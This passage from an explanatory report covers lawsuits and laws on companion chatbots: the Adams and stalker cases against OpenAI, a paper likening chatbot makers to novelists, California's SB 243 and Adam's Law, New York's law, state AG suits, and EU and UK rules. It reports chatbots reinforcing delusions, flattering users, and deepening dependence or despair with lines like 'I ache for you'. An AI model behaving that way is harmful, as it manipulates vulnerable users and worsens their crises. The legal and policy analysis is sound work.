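The lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death is different because her estate claims that ChatGPT helped make her son dangerous, as well as that OpenAI failed to warn her about him. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estate says the chatbot convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A company doesn't need a special relationship with someone to owe them reasonable care not to create a danger to them. The estate would still have to prove that the chatbot increased the danger and that OpenAI could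 have foreseen harm to other people.

A company's defence is weakest once it knows who is at risk, because blocking one named user's account is far easier than predicting which of millions of users will become violent. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. A San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable.

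### Is a chatbot's maker like a novelist?

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, apparently influenced by the hero's death. Most people wouldn't hold Goethe responsible. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) ask whether a chatbot's maker should be judged the same way.

Voinea and colleagues start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that readers of fiction play a game of make-believe. A reader can cry over a character without thinking the character is real, and a user can love a chatbot in the same way. This explains how a chatbot can affect people who know that it is software. They then apply a test under which people are morally responsible for harm if a reasonably careful person in their position could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.

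| Maker | What the maker can change after release | What the maker can observe | Where the experience ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Almost nothing, short of a new edition | Very little about any one reader | The last page |
| Game developer | Rules and content, through updates | Patterns in players' behaviour | Often the end of a level or mission |
| Chatbot company | Personality, warnings and limits, sometimes during a conversation | Individual conversations | No natural end |

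Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot companies are the most responsible, even though they have the least control over the exact words because each user helps write the story. These companies can see harm developing and intervene, whereas Goethe couldn't know that a particular reader was in despair or rewrite the next chapter for him. A company can be responsible without being able to predict which user will come to harm, if it could foresee the type of harm and failed to take reasonable steps.

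The paper also describes chatbots as "leaky" fiction, because companies weaken the boundary between the story and real life. Unlike a novel, which has a cover and chapters, a chatbot appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers the user's life and is available during everyday activities such as dinner. A company that designed its chatbot to feel like more than a story can't easily argue that users should have known it was only a story.

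The comparison with fiction fits Setzer's case better than some of the others. He was talking to a character from a television series, whereas Adam Raine first used a chatbot for homework, and Soelberg seems to have believed what his chatbot told him. A user who takes the replies as fact is not engaging in make-believe, and this makes the company's position worse, because a novelist can expect readers to know that they are reading a novel.

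A harder objection is that the argument depends on surveillance. If companies are responsible because they can read private conversations, they could reduce their responsibility by reading fewer. Voinea and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a company can foresee some dangers from a chatbot's design, without monitoring anyone. In this way it could foresee a user's attachment to a devoted companion, for example, but not a plan that appears only in one person's messages.

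The argument is weakest for a model that people download and run on their own computers. Its developer can't see the conversations or fix the copies, much like Goethe after his book was printed. The developer is still responsible for how it trained and tested the model before release.

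## What do legislators and public enforcers demand?

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but far fewer limit how emotional a chatbot's replies can be.

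### The laws in force in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition does not depend on how a product is marketed, so it probably covers ChatGPT. The law exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or technical help, some video game characters, and certain voice assistants on stand-alone speakers. A general assistant that also discusses heartbreak is unlikely to qualify for any of these exemptions.

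A company can't offer a companion chatbot in California unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The company must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. If it knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break.

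Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many such referrals, which would look like a success in the report.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025) defines an "AI companion" more narrowly than California's law does. The system must simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency,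 research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt, but the argument weakens the more the company promotes ChatGPT as a personal companion.

The requirement about unprompted questions could backfire by leading companies to make their chatbots ask fewer questions about how people feel. The chatbot that told the lonely man "I ache for you" asked him nothing, while the steadier one asked whom he would enjoy hearing from. A court would presumably consider the whole product rather than one exchange, but a company could still try to avoid the law this way.

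Companies covered by New York's law must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring the user to a crisis service. They must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, but the law doesn't give users a right to sue. A year-long violation could cost about $5.5 million, a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

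### What these laws miss

The lonely man never mentions suicide, so neither law would require a referral at any point in his conversation. Peart and colleagues likewise criticize both laws for leaving out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. They cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. If trained staff often miss the danger in person, a rule that relies on users to state it will also miss many people at risk.

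Some newer laws go further. Tobey and colleagues report that several states' protocols must also cover dangers such as severe emotional crises, violence to others or eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require additional steps when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must have a further response based on clinical best practice. This rule fits the evidence about long conversations better than a single hotline message does, but it applies only if the user expresses suicidal thoughts.

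A reminder every three hours could come long after a user has begun to spiral. At one round every two minutes, a user would complete 90 rounds before the first reminder, while the spiralling user in the minimal model reached the bottom of the scale in three rounds. A reminder could still help someone who has lost track of the time.

Telling people that a chatbot isn't human may also do little to help them. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points out that a chatbot can harm someone who knows what it is, and cites evidence that labels may even make users trust an AI system more. Labels are most likely to help people who think they are talking to a person.

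### Adam's Law

California's second companion law, SB 1119, comes much closer to regulating escalation itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a companion chatbot the same way SB 243 does. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

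For users under 18, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive flattery
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern

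By default, the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. Sessions are limited to an hour each and two hours a day in total. Only a parent can change these settings. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can continue a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them.

In the minimal model, less flattery and fewer claims of love could reduce each reply's effect on the user (q). Turning memory off would stop last week's despair from carrying over into this week's chat, and the time limits would reduce the number of rounds.

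If the lonely man were 15, the law would probably prohibit "I ache for you", which claims an emotion. It might also prohibit "I see you, even if they don't" as a claim to special understanding. But it would probably allow "Eight months of being invisible! That's heartbreaking", which intensifies his feelings without claiming any for the chatbot, because it has no explicit rule against emotional amplification. Because he is an adult, none of these limits would normally apply to him.

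When a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the law allows either response. Companies must also notify a parent, if practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. They must then keep the relevant records for at least three years, which could help families who sue.

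Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over violations of many of the safety requirements, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

| | SB 243 | New York's law | Adam's Law |
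|---|---|---|---|
| Main protections apply to | All users | All users | Users under 18 |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Referral to a crisis service | Detection and referral | Referral; a parent alert or direct crisis line if danger is imminent |
| Reminders and limits | Three-hourly reminders for known minors | Notice at the start and every three hours | Regular notices; one hour per session and two per day by default |
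| Limits on emotional language | None | None | Claims of emotion, simulated romance, excessive flattery |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Attorney general | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents |

Most of these requirements start on 1 July 2027. Adam's Law itself takes effect six months earlier and repeals SB 243's rules for minors, including the reminder every three hours. As written, the law therefore leaves California with no specific reminder rule for minors in the first half of 2027, though the crisis protocol will remain in force.

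### Other states and Congress

Nine of the twelve state laws, including those of Oregon and Washington, take effect in 2027. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", except for some narrow uses, which avoids much of the argument about what counts as a companion.

All the state laws except those of New York and Rhode Island have extra rules for minors. These generally include limits on emotional dependence and on manipulative engagement, such as offering points for continuing to chat. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Washington restricts chatbots from mimicking a romantic partnership with a minor, or from asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions, so a company there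 can't rely only on having tried to filter the bot's replies.

Colorado requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from giving minors replies that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". The replies it targets come close to the loop of isolation that Dohnány and colleagues describe, but it is unclear which measures would satisfy the requirement. In August 2026, the state's attorney general proposed rules that would take into account how well a company tests and monitors its chatbot and fixes problems. Those rules could encourage companies to test multi-turn conversations, which is easy to skip when they rely on filters that check single messages.

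Not every state has agreed to regulate. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives passed a package of child safety bills by a large majority in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, before a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, covering addictive design and chatbots. The committee unanimously approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, but Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. They do not appear to have done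 so by early December.

Some federal bills directly address emotional dependence. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a broad federal framework. A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Both bills focus on children, so they would do little for distressed adults.

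### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Public enforcers can sue without waiting for new chatbot laws. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a lawsuit in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states have the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

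CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) reports that the states' claims rest on state consumer protection laws. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples include ChatGPT assisting with suicide and violence, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and a pledge, which they say OpenAI never fulfilled, to spend more computing power on safety research.

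This approach avoids some of the obstacles families face. A family has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death, while a state can usually win a deception claim by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. Section 230 offers OpenAI little protection for its own statements, and the First Amendment offers little for misleading advertising. The same approach won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), though 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against that company.

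Deception claims are limited because a company can cure a deception by promising less. If OpenAI told parents plainly that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, its claims would be more accurate but the chats would be no safer. But a court order or settlement could also require changes to the product.

The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but describes this as a mistake that it quickly reversed. The evidence on emotional hooks comes from companion chatbots, not ChatGPT. The states therefore have better evidence that ChatGPT was sycophantic than that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, though internal documents could change this.

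OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" but acknowledged that no system is perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the states' claims. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September.

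### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children, develop characters, and make money from engagement.

The FTC issued these orders for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. They could still be valuable because the FTC can demand internal documents that outside researchers never see, such as tests of whether a warmer persona keeps people talking. Its similar study of social media and video streaming took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, so chatbots may change a great deal before the FTC reports its findings on them.

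### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

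According to the law's preamble, harm can build up over time, but Krook thinks the ban is unlikely to prevent a chatbot from reinforcing someone's negative mood over weeks or months through "seemingly insignificant conversations". One difficulty is that the ban applies only if a person's decision has been distorted. Giving up medication on a chatbot's advice is such a decision, but a person who becomes steadily more hopeless may not make any particular decision until it is too late. An enforcer would also have to show that the chatbot's warmth was a manipulative technique, when many people value it as kindness.

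The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to injured users. It states that software is a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. It covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which could include a psychotic episode but would not include an evening of distress. As with strict liability in the United States, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

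The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume that the defect caused the harm, provided that the claimant shows this is likely. It is unclear how much this would help in a suicide case, where the hardest question may be what was happening in the person's mind rather than in the software.

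European companies could also adapt the argument about ideas that Character Technologies made in *Garcia*. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed harmful health advice. A claim about a missing crisis safeguard would avoid this problem better than a claim about the chatbot's words.

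EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. Someone harmed by an older version of a chatbot must rely on the old rules, though a major update may count as a new product. If a country is late, people there can't directly enforce the directive against a private company, so whether users can rely on it will at first depend on where they live.

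### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, pornography sites, and services where users can encounter other people's content. In 2024, its regulator, Ofcom, said the Act covers sites where users create chatbots and share them with others, as on Character.AI. The Act can also cover a chatbot that searches the web.

Peart and colleagues write that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions. Those definitions depend on how a service works rather than how dangerous it is. The same reply to a suicidal teenager could fall under the Act if it came from a character that another user had published, but not if it came from an assistant in a private chat.

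Closing the gap would make companies address content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm, but it would do little about escalation through sympathetic messages. A chatbot that tells a lonely person "They have no idea who they're shutting out" could make that person feel worse without promoting suicide.

### Objections to the new rules

One objection to these laws is that a company could comply by adding a hotline number and a notice every three hours, while leaving the rest of its chatbot unchanged. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms have also lobbied for wording that would exempt some of their key products. In California, compliance doesn't give a company immunity, because both of the state's laws leave the company's other legal duties in place. A jury might still look favorably on a company that had followed every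 rule.

Stricter rules risk taking away support that people value. A company that bars children avoids most of the requirements of Adam's Law, so some companies may decide that barring them is cheaper than protecting them. *AB 2023*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a closely related bill, records a startup group's objection that the costs would fall too heavily on small companies and a children's advocacy institute's objection that the bill didn't go far enough. Adam's Law partly addresses the startup group's concern by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032.

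Losing a chatbot matters more to people who have few alternatives, and Peart and colleagues cite figures showing that 157 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. The time limits in Adam's Law could also cut off a teenager in the middle of a crisis, because the law makes no explicit exception for crises. The direct crisis line is some protection, but only if the company recognises the danger and the teenager uses the line. But users may also value a chatbot that is gradually replacing better sources of help. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment in which people with a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

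Age checks reduce users' privacy. Eichen and Leong explain that a phone's operating system will pass the user's age bracket to the app, which reveals fairly little. People who use a web browser may need to show identification or have software estimate their age from their face, because California's proposed rules don't accept a user's own statement of their age. Someone who wants to discuss abuse or suicidal thoughts anonymously might give up at that point.

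A company can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children, but it then can't lift the default limits until it actually knows that a user is an adult. Adults would have to either prove their age or accept a one-hour session limit. The shorter sessions might incidentally help some distressed adults.

Laws that limit what a chatbot can say may be the hardest to defend in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because children have free speech rights. The 2025 ruling that allowed age checks on pornography sites doesn't obviously extend to chatbots, since most of what chatbots write is legal for children to read. States usually have more freedom to require a factual disclosure, such as "this is an AI", than to ban flattery or declarations of love.

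California can argue that a chatbot deceives a consumer when it tells a child it loves them, and that banning such statements doesn't deprive children of any ideas. This argument is reasonable for the ban on claims of emotion, but weaker for the ban on flattery "disproportionate to the context". A company has to know in advance how much praise is too much for a 14-year-old who has just shared a poem, and reasonable people would disagree. OpenAI supports Adam's Law, so a challenge is more likely to come from another company or a free speech group.
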